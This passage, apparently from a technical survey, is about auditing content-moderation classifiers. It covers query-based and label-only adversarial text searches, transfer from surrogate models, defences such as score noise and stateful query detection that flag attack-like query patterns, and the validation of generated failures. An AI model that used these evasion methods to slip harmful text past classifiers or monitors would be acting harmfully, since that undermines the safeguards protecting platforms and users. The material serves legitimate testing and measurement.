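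Maximising the score alone would produce many versions of one failure, so Lee and colleagues subtract a penalty for word sequences that a candidate shares with failures already found. They also cap f⁺, the score that later candidates must beat, so that an extremely offensive reply does not set it too high. A message that draws a mildly offensive reply still counts as an improvement if it is new.

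One pool held a million messages generated by the language model Bloom, and the target was BlenderBot-3B, a chatbot with 3 billion parameters. With a limit of 20,000 queries, or 2% of the pool, the editing version found more than three times as many failures as the baselines, and the failures were more varied. An earlier approach by Perez and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues discuss, would have needed the chatbot's replies to the entire pool.

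These counts depend on the classifier used as the judge. For chatbots, it read the user's message and the reply together, so an offensive message could have raised the score of a harmless reply. Wichers and colleagues ran into this problem with their gradient search. Across four pools, Lee and colleagues report correlations of 0.24 to 0.46 between the score of the message alone and the combined score. They treat the message's score as easily obtained extra information for the Gaussian process, but part of the correlation may come from scoring the same words twice.

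A tester could use the method on a moderation classifier with a pool of texts that people have already labelled. Any text that the classifier labels differently is then a valid failure without further checking, while edited texts would need new judgements. Because of the method's central assumption, its Gaussian process over sentence embeddings is good at locating a topic or style on which the classifier does badly. It is less suited to isolated failures such as the change from "USA" to "us", where two almost identical texts get different labels. The standard calculation also takes eight times as long when the number of past queries doubles, so Lee and colleagues fit the model to a subset of them.

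### Replaced models, noisy scores and query monitoring

The result of a score-based search applies to the model that returned the scores. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 27 October 2025 as the shutdown date for the company's text-moderation models, with omni-moderation as the replacement. A failure rate measured on the older models in 2024 therefore describes a classifier that nobody can query now. The replacement has probably fixed some of the failures, since OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that the new model did better in 98% of the 40 languages tested.

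A provider can also alter the scores to hinder people who search for texts that get past the classifier. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) compares several such defences on image classifiers. The table shows how often three published search methods succeeded against one classifier of small images, with at most 1,000 queries per image.

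| Search | No defence | Random noise on the logits | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit (estimates a gradient) | 82.7% | 12.5% | 0.9% |
| Square (tries random square patches) | 87.8% | 21.0% | 4.2% |
| BruSLe (changes a few pixels) | 79.8% | 68.6% | 38.6% |

Adding random noise to the scores works as a defense because a search depends on small differences between them. A known weakness is that anyone can submit the same input repeatedly and average the results, though this can take many submissions. Suppose two texts differ by 0.01 in their true scores and the service adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score it returns. Reducing the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.005 takes 200 submissions of each text.

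Javeri and colleagues propose a defence called gradient confusion. It computes the classifier's gradient and changes the returned probabilities so that differences between them point the search in a wrong direction, while the most probable label stays the same. Averaging doesn't help because the defence adds no randomness.

This defence would not affect an auditor who measures error rates from labels, but it would mislead one who relies on scores as badly as it would an attacker. On a larger image collection, it changed the probabilities returned for an image by an average total of 0.58. In a classifier with two labels, a change of that size would move the harm score by 0.29. A text with a true score of 0.85 could then receive 0.56, which would still be classified as harmful at a threshold of 0.5 but as harmless for a customer who has set 0.7. This is a good reason for moderation services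 to avoid the defence, which Javeri and colleagues did not test on text.

The provider can also leave the scores unchanged and monitor the queries. A search submits long runs of nearly identical inputs, which ordinary users seldom do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector based on this difference, built for an image classifier that returned only labels. The detector stores compact encodings of each account's recent queries and measures the average distance from each new query to its 50 nearest neighbours among them. If the distance is too small, the detector raises an alarm, and the provider can close the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm.

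One gradient-estimating search needed 325,200 queries on average to succeed and set off 6,377 alarms in a detector that compares each query with earlier ones. A search that follows the decision boundary needed 14,720 queries and set off 288 alarms. Both searches set off about one alarm per 51 queries. The detector could hardly have reacted sooner, because it needs 50 earlier queries for comparison and can empty its record after each alarm. When Chen and colleagues disguised the gradient-estimating search's queries with simple image changes, the search still set off at least a hundred alarms on average.

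An auditor's queries would look the same. The swap search described above submits 1,000 versions of one sentence, and a comparable detector for text would raise about 19 alarms. False alarms might be more common in moderation than with images, because a platform sends all its users' comments through one account, and people post many near-copies of the same greeting, slogan or joke.

A detector that sees only the queries cannot distinguish an audit from an attack, so an auditor does better to arrange the test with the provider beforehand. The agreement can cover unaltered scores, a fixed model version, an exemption from monitoring and a larger query budget. Perspective's team, for example, raised the query quota for Saglam and Kalogerias.

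## What can be tested when only a label, or nothing, comes back?

A label tells the tester which side of the threshold a text is on, but not how far away the threshold is. If s(x) is the harm score and t is the threshold, the service returns

y(x) = 1 (harmful) if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 (harmless) otherwise

This is a step function, flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, where it jumps. Suppose an edit lowers the soup sentence's score from 0.31 to 0.25 while the threshold is 0.5. A tester who sees scores learns that the edit moved the text away from the boundary, but one who sees only labels gets "harmless" both times. With labels, the slope estimate from the previous section, [y(x + μu) − y(x)] / μ, is zero when both points lie on the same side of the boundary. When they lie on opposite sides, it is 1/μ or −1/μ, and its size depends only on the tester's choice of μ.

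Each answer also carries little information. A choice between two labels carries at most one bit, and it carries that much only when both are equally likely. If the tester gives one of the labels a 99.5% probability, the answer carries 0.045 bits on average. A score rounded to three decimals can carry almost 10 bits.

Some services return a little more information, such as Qwen3Guard with its three labels (up to 1.6 bits) or OpenAI's endpoint with its 13 category labels. If a customer can set the threshold, a tester can submit the same text at different thresholds and halve the range of possible scores each time. Ten labels determine the score to within 0.001, so the tester effectively has score access but needs ten times as many queries.

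### The arithmetic of random testing

The simplest test needs no search. The tester submits texts that people have already labelled and counts the disagreements. If a share p of the candidates fail, finding one failure takes 1/p queries on average, and the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.5%, finding the first failure takes 200 queries on average. The chance of finding at least one failure is only 63% after 200 queries and reaches 95% after 598.

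| Share of candidates that fail | Average queries for one failure | Queries for a 95% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 598 |
| 0.05% | 2,000 | 5,990 |

The last column is also useful when a test finds no failures. If none of 598 random candidates fails, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.5% of such candidates fail. This bound applies only to texts like those in the pool, so a result from film reviews can't be extended to slang.

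The Metropolis–Hastings sampler from the previous section also works with labels alone. The classifier term becomes a constant for texts with the unwanted label and zero for the others. Until the chain reaches its first text with the wanted label, that term is the same for every candidate, so the classifier doesn't guide the chain. After that, the chain tends to stay among texts with the wanted label. With a constant of 3, it accepts only 5% of proposed moves back to the unwanted label when the other terms are equal. The sampler is therefore better at producing variations on a known failure than at finding the first one.

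### Working back from a changed label

Most small edits leave the label unchanged, so label-only searches cross the decision boundary first and then work back towards it. Suppose a toy classifier adds up points for words and flags any text with 4 or more. It gives a harmless restaurant complaint 6 points, and the tester wants to know which words are responsible. Four of the words have synonyms that would lower the total by 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 points.

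Replacing one word at a time reveals nothing, because the total never falls below 4.5 and all four queries return "harmful". Replacing all four words at once brings the total down to 3, and the label changes. The tester can then restore each original word on its own. Restoring the first gives 4.5 points and restoring the second gives 4, so the classifier flags the text again. Restoring the third or the fourth leaves the label at "harmless". The tester learns from these four queries which words matter, because the text is close enough to the boundary for a single word to change its label.

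For longer texts, the tester can restore words in groups. If two versions of a text differ in 16 words and have different labels, restoring eight of those words shows which half of the list contains a label change. Three more queries narrow this to two texts that differ in one word but have different labels. If careful judges give both texts the same label, the classifier must be wrong about one of them. The tester can find this error without seeing a score.

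Near the boundary, labels can replace slopes in estimating the gradient. Let x be a point on the boundary, and let z_i be +1 if the label at x + μu_i is "harmful" and −1 if it is "harmless". For small μ, the average of z_i u_i over many random directions u_i points along the gradient. With 50 directions in 15,360 dimensions, the cosine between this average and the true gradient is about 0.046, compared with 0.057 for exact slopes. This works for images, where any small change gives another valid image, but searches on text have to change whole words. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) combines gradient-free optimisation on images with gradients from a surrogate model to use fewer queries.

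### TextHacker and OASIS

*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of search to text. It replaces words with synonyms at random until the label changes, then works back towards the original text, using each new label to learn which words matter. An attempt counted as a success if it changed the label while changing less than a quarter of the words. With 2,000 queries per text, the method succeeded against a BERT classifier on 63% to 87% of texts, depending on which of five datasets of news stories, reviews and questions was used. With 500 queries, it succeeded on 68% to 70% of texts in three sentence-pair tasks.

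Information from queries near the boundary barely raised the success rate, but it reduced the number of words changed. On long film reviews, the full method succeeded on 81.5% of texts and changed 3.4% of their words. When Yu and colleagues had the second stage choose synonyms at random, the method succeeded on 80.2% and changed 5.3% of the words. As in the toy example, replacing many words at once produced the first changed label, and later queries brought the text closer to the original.

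On the same reviews, a genetic search that could see the classifier's scores succeeded on only 50.9% of texts. This does not mean that labels are better than scores, because in a separate experiment the genetic search kept only four candidate texts at a time and succeeded on 88.2%, more than TextHacker. It changed 9.4% of the words, well within the limit.

In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) observed that different label-only searches fail on different texts. OASIS therefore runs three existing searches in sequence, ending with TextHacker, and moves to the next when one fails. The three share a limit of 1,000 queries per text. The researchers chose the sequence using their own film-review classifier, then reused it unchanged on other classifiers. Their limits on edits were stricter than TextHacker's original ones. At most 10% of the words could change, and a program had to rate the new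 text's similarity to the original at 0.9 or higher.

The table gives success rates for DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 language model. HQAAttack, the first search in the sequence, was also the strongest single method in all eight tests.

| Classifier and texts | OASIS | HQAAttack alone | TextHacker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 44.8% | 43.8% | 15.1% |
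| DistilBERT, news | 36.8% | 32.5% | 9.8% |
| DistilBERT, questions | 61.2% | 55.6% | 21.8% |
| DistilBERT, business reviews | 75.1% | 73.9% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5, film reviews | 42.0% | 37.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5, news | 41.2% | 40.4% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5, questions | 56.5% | 55.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5, business reviews | 64.2% | 61.3% | 32.0% |

The gain from combining searches is noticeable in some rows and tiny in others. In the paper's test on questions with Qwen2.5, HQAAttack alone succeeded on 55.8% of texts, but a hand-built sequence that began with HQAAttack and added two more searches succeeded on only 49.5%. This drop is hard to explain, because the later searches start only after the first has failed and so should not lower the rate. It makes OASIS's 0.7-point lead on that dataset weak evidence of a gain.

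TextHacker's success rate depends heavily on the number of queries allowed and the limits on changes to the text. In 2022, it succeeded on 81.7% of news stories against a word-based convolutional network, an older type of classifier. In the OASIS tests, which allowed half as many queries and limited changes more strictly, it succeeded on 43.3% of texts against the same type of classifier. A tester who reports a success rate should also give the query budget and the limits on changes.

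Neither paper tested a classifier of harmful content in these experiments. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2025) came closer to moderation by testing classifiers of propaganda, rumours and false claims under query limits meant to be realistic. TextHacker and OASIS also relied mainly on software to check that the altered texts kept their meaning. In a small human check of TextHacker, 20 volunteers labelled 20 altered film reviews, and 84.5% of their labels matched those of the originals. Some of the classifiers' apparent errors may therefore have been correct labels for texts whose meaning had changed.

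These searches also take many queries. If OASIS used all 1,000 queries on every text and succeeded on 60%, each changed label would take about 1,700 queries. Random testing would do equally well if one candidate in 1,700 failed. The actual number is lower because the search stops when it succeeds, but a tester with a pool in which 0.5% of texts fail would still do better to submit the pool. A boundary search makes more sense for a particular text or when random testing has found nothing. It also sends long runs of near-identical queries, which the monitoring described earlier is designed to detect.

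### Using another model's gradient

A tester with no access to the classifier gets no labels, so any gradient has to come from a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one. The test succeeds to the extent that texts that fool the surrogate also fool the closed classifier, which is called transfer.

The toy classifier from the first section shows how transfer depends on the cosine between the two classifiers' gradients. Suppose the surrogate calculates 2x − y, with gradient (2, −1), and the closed classifier calculates 2x + y, with gradient (2, 1). If the tester lowers x by 0.2 and raises y by 0.1, the surrogate's result falls by 0.5 and the closed classifier's by 0.3, which is 60% as much and matches the cosine of 0.6. If the closed classifier calculated x + 2y instead, the cosine would be 0 and the same change would not affect its result.

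In the previous section, 100 score queries gave a direction with a cosine of only 0.06. A surrogate with even a moderate cosine, such as 0.2, would give a better direction without any queries, but a tester with no access cannot measure the cosine to find out how good the surrogate is.

Models trained on similar examples tend to make similar errors, so shared training data should help transfer. Na, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Q-FAKER*, use this to explain why a rival method, CT-GAT, beat theirs on the toxicity dataset HSOL, which CT-GAT had used in training. They also expect an advantage when the two models belong to the same family, as when a search that takes its substitute words from BERT is used against classifiers built on BERT. A shared definition of the task matters too, because a spam filter's gradient has little to do with toxicity.

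A test input can fail to transfer even between similar models if their thresholds differ. Suppose the change above lowers the quantity inside σ in the closed classifier from 1 to 0.7, so the score falls from 0.73 to 0.67. If the score threshold is 0.7, the label changes from harmful to harmless, but if it is 0.5, the label stays harmful.

Transfer can also be misjudged when the surrogate and the closed classifier have different policies. Suppose a surrogate trained to catch all insults misses one, and the closed classifier, whose policy covers only threats, passes the same text. The error appears to transfer, but passing the text is correct under the closed classifier's policy. The judges therefore have to apply that policy, which the tester may know only from a public summary.

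Test inputs can also be generated without a surrogate. Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue in *CT-GAT* that surrogates can be impractical and resource-intensive. They instead train a model to rewrite texts, using altered texts found in earlier searches against other classifiers. Collecting those texts also takes a lot of resources. Na and colleagues put CT-GAT's training data at 1.5 million altered texts, compared with 0.2 million ordinary labelled texts for their own method.

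### What Q-faker measured

Q-faker uses a surrogate classifier's gradient to steer a language model as it rewrites part of a text. It makes one attempt per text and sends no queries to the classifier being tested. The surrogate is trained for the same task on a different dataset, such as another collection of emails if the classifier is a spam filter. This is a realistic setup for a tester without access to the classifier, although the tester still has to know the classifier's task.

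Na and colleagues took 1,000 test texts from each dataset and used a BERT classifier as the target. The rival methods could send up to 10 queries per text.

| Dataset | Content | Average length | Q-faker | CT-GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDENCE | Sensitive information | 22 | 54.6% | 4.1% |
| FAS | Sensitive information | 29 | 43.3% | 10.0% |
| Assassin | Spam | 309 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Enron | Spam | 312 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

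On HSOL, CT-GAT was ahead by about 2.7 percentage points. Na and colleagues also gave the rewritten HSOL texts to four language models used as classifiers without further training. Q-faker's success rate was between 42% and 44% on Llama 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and 8.8% on DeepSeek 7B. CT-GAT's was between 3% and 9%.

The success rates vary too much for a single figure to describe how well failures transfer. At 54.6%, a tester who later gets label access would need about two submissions per changed label, but at 0.7% they would need about 143, which is hardly better than random testing with a failure rate of 0.5%. Length may explain part of the difference. The spam texts are more than ten times as long as the others, so the unchanged part of an email still contains plenty of evidence of spam.

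The limit of 10 queries strongly favours Q-faker. A search that tests words one at a time can barely begin in 10 queries, and two of the methods compared, PWWS and TextFooler, changed no labels on these four datasets. TextHacker and OASIS were allowed 100 to 200 times as many queries. The table therefore shows that Q-faker is useful when queries are almost unavailable, but not that it is better than a search with an ordinary query limit.

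A second experiment is fairer because no method had access to the target while generating texts. Na and colleagues let the competing methods query a BERT classifier without limit, then submitted the resulting texts to the target, a convolutional network trained on different data. Q-faker again used its own surrogate.

| Method | Product reviews | Toxicity (HSOL) | Spam (Assassin) | Sensitive information (FAS) |
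|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 4.4% | 37.0% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 4.0% | 49.4% | 17.7% | 33.8% |
| CT-GAT | 4.2% | 43.2% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| Q-faker | 6.4% | 49.4% | 23.5% | 64.6% |

On toxicity, the dataset closest to content moderation, an ordinary word-substitution search on a surrogate transferred exactly as well as Q-faker. The dataset made more difference than the method, and all four methods did far better on toxicity than on product reviews.

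### Did the classifiers make a mistake?

Q-faker keeps the first half of each text and rewrites the rest, so the harmful part may be gone and the new label correct. In the published example, two named people who "were part of enrons office of the chairman" in the original are in "the same enrons group" after the rewrite. This removes the detail about their position, so a classifier that no longer labels the sentence sensitive may be right.

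Several of the paper's other results fit this explanation. On Jigsaw, another toxicity dataset, keeping less than half of the original text raised the success rate but sharply lowered similarity in meaning to the original. Giving more weight to the surrogate's guidance raised the success rate only slightly. This suggests that much of the effect comes from replacing half the text rather than from the gradient. A tester who adapts the method should also run it without the surrogate's guidance and compare the success rates.

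The similar results on three language models may mean that the models share a weakness that transfers well. They could also mean that about 40% of the rewritten texts were no longer toxic, in which case any good classifier would change its label on about 40% of them. Na and colleagues' finding that Q-faker's success rates stayed fairly steady across several families of target model could likewise reflect either strong transfer or correct classification of texts that were no longer toxic.

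Automatic similarity scores are low, though they do not settle the question. On a scale where 1 means the same meaning, the rewritten texts averaged 0.53 on HSOL and 0.57 on Jigsaw, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for BERT-Attack, which swaps single words.

The human check is more favourable. Four people labelled 50 pairs of original and rewritten texts from each of two datasets. On FAS, they correctly labelled 84% of the originals and 82% of the rewritten texts. On the other dataset, the figures were 97% and 94%. If these results hold in general, most rewritten texts kept their labels. But with only 50 texts, the true figure behind the 82% could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 90%.

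The second dataset is also unclear. Na and colleagues write that the pairs came from FAS and HSOL, but their results table lists FAS and Assassin. If the table is right, nobody checked whether the rewritten toxic texts were still toxic. They describe the pairs as randomly selected, but don't specify that they sampled only rewrites that changed the classifier's label. If the sample included unsuccessful rewrites, those could hide a problem among the successful ones.

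Success in these tests also means any change away from the original label, so the rates mix missed harm with over-flagging.

A tester with several surrogates might keep only the texts that all of them appear to get wrong, hoping these transfer best. This filter also tends to select texts whose correct label has changed, because good models will agree on the new label and so appear to be wrong. Judges therefore need to label the remaining texts, which uses no queries, before the tester runs the closed classifier on them.

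## When is a generated input a real failure of the classifier?

Suppose a tester generates 1,000 texts that are meant to be harmful, and the classifier passes 300 of them. If the tester trusts the intended labels, the failure rate is 30%. Human judges then read the 300 texts and find only 120 of them harmful. The classifier was right about the other 180, so the failure rate is 12%.

Even the 12% is a share of all generated texts, not of the harmful ones. To find out what share of harmful texts the classifier misses, the judges also have to read the 700 texts it flagged. Suppose they find 630 of these harmful.

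| | Judges: harmful | Judges: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: harmful | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Classifier: harmless | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The classifier missed 120 of the 750 harmful texts, or 16%. It also flagged 70 of the 250 harmless ones, which a tester who read only the passed texts would have missed. If reading every text is impractical, the judges can read a random sample. Had they read 50 of the 300 passed texts and found 20 harmful, the estimated failure rate would still be 12% of all 1,000 texts, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 16%.

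A generated text should keep the right label, read as language, be something that could plausibly turn up in use, and differ from the failures the developer already knows about. Automatic measures can reduce the reading needed for each of these four checks, but people still make the final decision.

### Does the text keep its label?

Most methods change a labelled text and assume that the label still applies. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) had people check texts from four published generation techniques and found that 44% were false alarms. In one false alarm, a film review's description of the film changed from "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork", but the label stayed negative.

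The usual automatic check is sentence similarity, which compares the embeddings of the two texts. The score often stays high when a one-word change alters the meaning, because most of the words are the same. If 19 of 20 words match perfectly and the last has no similarity to the word it replaced, the average is still 0.95. AEON, a scoring method proposed by Huang and colleagues, also compares the five tokens around each change, where the same swap gives 0.80. In their tests against human judgements, AEON's area under the ROC curve averaged 0.742, which means it would rank a text with a changed meaning as more suspect than one with an unchanged meaning about 74% of the time. That is accurate enough to choose which texts people should read first, but not to decide labels.

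Counting the changed words also does not help determine whether a text keeps its original label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about film and business reviews altered by nine word-substitution methods. Every altered review had fooled a sentiment classifier, but it is unclear whether the texts in Q-faker's human check had fooled a classifier. People gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews, and the number of changed words had no measurable effect on this share.

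The other 28.1% overstates the effect of the alterations, because people also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of unaltered texts. The difference, about 17 percentage points, is a fairer estimate. Results also varied greatly by method. People chose the original label 87.5% of the time for the best method, but only 55.4% of the time for two others, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. A tester should include some unaltered seed texts among those the judges read, to measure how often the judges disagree with the original labels.

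### Using a language model as the judge

A language model can be used to compare meanings and might detect how the word "sparkling" changes a review's meaning. But a language model used to judge harm is itself a content-moderation classifier, and it may make the same errors as the classifier being tested.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges, including Llama Guard 3, with human labels on language models' replies to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Changing a threshold would not have fixed this. For one judge, the area under the ROC curve on one model's replies ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

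These judges would probably do better on ordinary replies, because people labelled only the replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This selection left out the obvious refusals and kept many texts that mislead judges. A tester has a similar sample, however, because a search also collects texts that have misled a classifier.

The paper does not make clear how often the judge that flagged the replies was right. It counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, when the counts imply 22% and 78%. The counts fit better with its remark that labels became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale. If the counts are correct, only 22% of the flagged replies were harmful.

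Using several judges is not a reliable solution. When all the other judges were wrong about a reply, the remaining one was usually wrong too. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right about half the time.

A tester who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct the overall success rate, but not the individual labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each reported success rate by the judge's precision. In the opening example, the reported rate of 30% becomes 12%, because only 40% of the passed texts were harmful. In one of the paper's comparisons, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

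Another correction uses both of the judge's error rates. If a share θ of the texts is harmful, a judge with recall r and false positive rate f will mark a share m as harmful:

m = rθ + f(1 − θ), so θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses this formula. A language model with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 20% would have marked 144 of the 300 passed texts as harmful, or 48%. The formula gives (0.48 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.4, or 120 texts, which is the correct number.

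If a judge is no better than chance, r equals f and the formula divides by zero. The tester also has to measure r and f on a human-labelled sample of the same kind of text. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges' accuracy varied with the model that wrote the replies and the method that produced the prompts, so error rates from one search may not apply to the next.

### Does it read as language?

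The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, that repeating a passage lowers perplexity without improving the text, and that punctuation can change it a great deal. A tester can therefore use perplexity to compare texts of similar length and format, but should check for repetition separately. Huang and colleagues' fluency score, which measures how well a language model predicts each token from the words around it, agreed only weakly with people's judgments, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.63.

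Perplexity is even less reliable when the search has been minimising it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into this problem while working on a classifier to filter out text continuations that describe injuries (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). According to a later forum comment by a former member of the team, the search often returned strings of seemingly random words when the generator was small, such as GPT-Neo, and the threshold was badly tuned. The generator wrongly gave these strings a fairly high probability, and the classifier wrongly gave them a low injury score.

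There are so many such strings that some will score well on both models, as in the earlier toy example with a million nonsense texts. The comment is a recollection without figures, so we can't tell from it how common such strings were or how large a generator has to be to avoid them. A sensible precaution is to rescore the results with a larger language model that played no part in the search. This removes strings that scored well because of errors specific to the generator, but not those that scored well because of errors the two language models share. People can quickly discard any remaining gibberish, which is much easier to recognise than harm.

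The judges should ask whether they can understand a text, not whether its grammar is correct, because real comments are full of mistakes. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people saw grammar errors in 38.9% of the altered texts, while a grammar checker found them in only 17.7%. People were also less likely to suspect a computer when they saw errors.

### Could it plausibly occur?

A readable text can still be one that nobody would write. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) proposes testing for this by showing judges a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and asking which ones a computer has altered. An altered text passes if no more than a chosen share of the judges identify it as altered.

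When Dyrmishi and colleagues asked a similar question, people suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the originals. A rate of 21.4% is a reasonable target for a generator, since people suspect real text that often. Suspicion depended heavily on clarity. People suspected 86.8% of the texts whose meaning was not clear to them, but only 25.5% of those whose meaning was very clear.

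*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* also suggests training a model to make these guesses. A tester could then sort thousands of texts, but the model might recognise only text from the generators that produced its training examples. Low perplexity isn't enough either, because a fluent sentence can still describe something that no user of the platform would discuss.

How natural a generated text must look to count as a real failure depends on whose texts the classifier has to handle. If the tester is concerned about ordinary users, they can drop texts that look machine-made. People who deliberately try to get harmful text past a classifier don't mind if it looks odd, so a tester concerned about them should keep a strange text as long as readers still find it harmful. The best evidence that a kind of text occurs in practice is a similar text in the platform's logs, which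 outside testers can seldom see.

### Is it a new failure?

Suppose 90 of the 120 valid failures in the opening example contain the same slang word, and the other 30 fall into ten patterns. The developer then has 11 problems to fix rather than 120.

A program can easily remove exact copies. It can also group texts that share word sequences, as Lee and colleagues' penalty does, or texts with similar embeddings. But these measures compare wording or topic, while the developer needs to know the cause of each failure. They can separate texts on different topics that fail because of the same word, and group nearly identical texts that fail for different reasons. A language model could suggest what a group of failures has in common, but someone would need to test that suggestion on the classifier.

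The tester can check whether the slang word is the cause with a few more queries, by replacing it with an ordinary equivalent in each of the 90 texts. If the classifier now flags them all, the word was the cause and the 90 texts count as one failure. If it still passes 20 of them, it misses those 20 for some other reason as well.

### Why search success is not a failure rate

Even if all 120 failures passed every check, the 12% rate would not measure how often the classifier fails in use. The generator was designed to produce texts that the classifier gets wrong, and users' texts come from a different distribution.

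In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability. That probability is defined only once researchers state where the texts come from, what counts as success and under what conditions the search runs. The paper likens careless use of success rates to a medical study comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

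Such mismatches often come from the number of attempts. A method that succeeds on 1% of attempts will succeed at least once on about 63% of seed texts if it makes 100 independent attempts on each. One paper could therefore report 1% and another 63% for the same method and classifier.

A definition of success can be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling a reply unsafe whenever it contains the word "hibiscus". "The classifier passed a text that was meant to be harmful" is a better definition, but the opening example shows that it can still be wrong more often than right.

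### Recovering the rate by reweighting

The reweighting described earlier lets a tester work back from the samples to the failure rate in ordinary text. Suppose failures make up 0.1% of ordinary text, and the sampler multiplies their weight by e⁵, or about 148. Their share of the samples is then

0.001 × e⁵ / (0.001 × e⁵ + 0.999) = 12.9%

About 129 of 1,000 samples would be failures, compared with an average of one in 1,000 ordinary texts. To undo the extra weight, the tester counts each failure as 1/148 of a text. The 129 failures then count as 0.87 texts and the other 871 samples count in full, so the estimated failure rate is 0.87 out of 871.87, or 0.1%.

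This is a simple case of importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of a text under the ordinary distribution and q(x) is its probability under the sampling distribution, then

failure rate under p = average of F(x) · p(x) / q(x) over samples from q

Here F(x) is 1 for a valid failure and 0 for any other text. The example is a best case, because a real classifier term also raises the weight of harmless texts.

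The correction works only if the tester knows the sampling distribution. Suppose a sampler is meant to multiply the weight of failures by e⁵ but actually multiplies it by e⁶. Failures would then make up 28.8% of the samples, and dividing their weight by e⁵ would give a failure rate of 0.27%, almost three times too high. An ordinary search for the lowest energy is worse, because the tester usually cannot calculate q(x) for the texts it returns.

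Even when the sampling distribution is known, it can give too little probability to some failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare outputs of language models, calls this under-coverage. Suppose half of the failures lie far from the tester's seed texts, so the sampler divides their weight by 148 instead of multiplying it by 148. Such a failure would appear about once in 320,000 samples and would then count as 148 ordinary texts. A run of 1,000 samples would almost certainly contain none, and the estimated failure rate would be 0.05% instead of 0.1%.

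A common warning sign of uneven weights is a low effective sample size. If a_i is the weight p/q of sample i, then

effective sample size = (Σ a_i)² / Σ a_i²

In this example it would be about 930 out of 1,000, which looks good because the missing failures don't affect the formula until one is found. Sampling from several very different seeds is a better safeguard.

The judges' mistakes also matter more after reweighting. If they wrongly mark one ordinary text as a failure, that text counts 148 times as much as a real failure and raises the estimate from 0.10% to 0.21%. Dobi and colleagues describe the same danger in measuring rare violations. If 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all detections are false.

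Pinterest has used reweighting every day for over a year to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its policies. It samples posts according to how often people saw them and how risky a model rates them, has a language model label the sample, and weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection. A small constant in the formula gives even the posts rated least risky some chance of selection. When an estimate jumps, experts review the posts that influenced it most. The weights are trustworthy because Pinterest sets the selection probabilities itself. But the method samples only existing posts, so it cannot measure how a classifier would treat texts that nobody has posted.

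### Gradient-based importance sampling

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used gradients to construct a sampling distribution for estimating how often a small language model would choose a given token next when the input was a random string. Estimating how often a guard model gives a particular single-token verdict is a similar problem.

The experiments used three models and eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. Running each model on 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution gave the true probabilities. Each estimation method was then tested on tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and was limited to 65,536 model calls.

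One of their methods chooses the token at each position i independently:

q_i(x_i) ∝ p_i(x_i) · exp(s_i(x_i) / T)

Here s_i(x_i) is the average gradient of the target token's logit for placing token x_i at position i, and the temperature T controls how strongly the gradient counts. The method alternates between sampling inputs and updating s. The positions are independent, so q(x) is a product over positions and the weight p(x)/q(x) is easy to calculate. But the method treats the effects of separate tokens as additive, so it can miss a case where the model produces the target only when the last two tokens are the same.

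Their other method lets tokens interact:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M(x) / T)

where M(x) is the target token's logit for the whole input. In the notation used earlier, this is the energy function U(x) = −log p(x) − M(x)/T, a fluency term plus a classifier term. The sampler picks a position at random, uses the gradient to propose a new token there, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings correction.

Both methods beat random sampling and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. The independent version did better on the smaller models, and the Metropolis–Hastings version did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this difference to stronger interactions between tokens in larger models.

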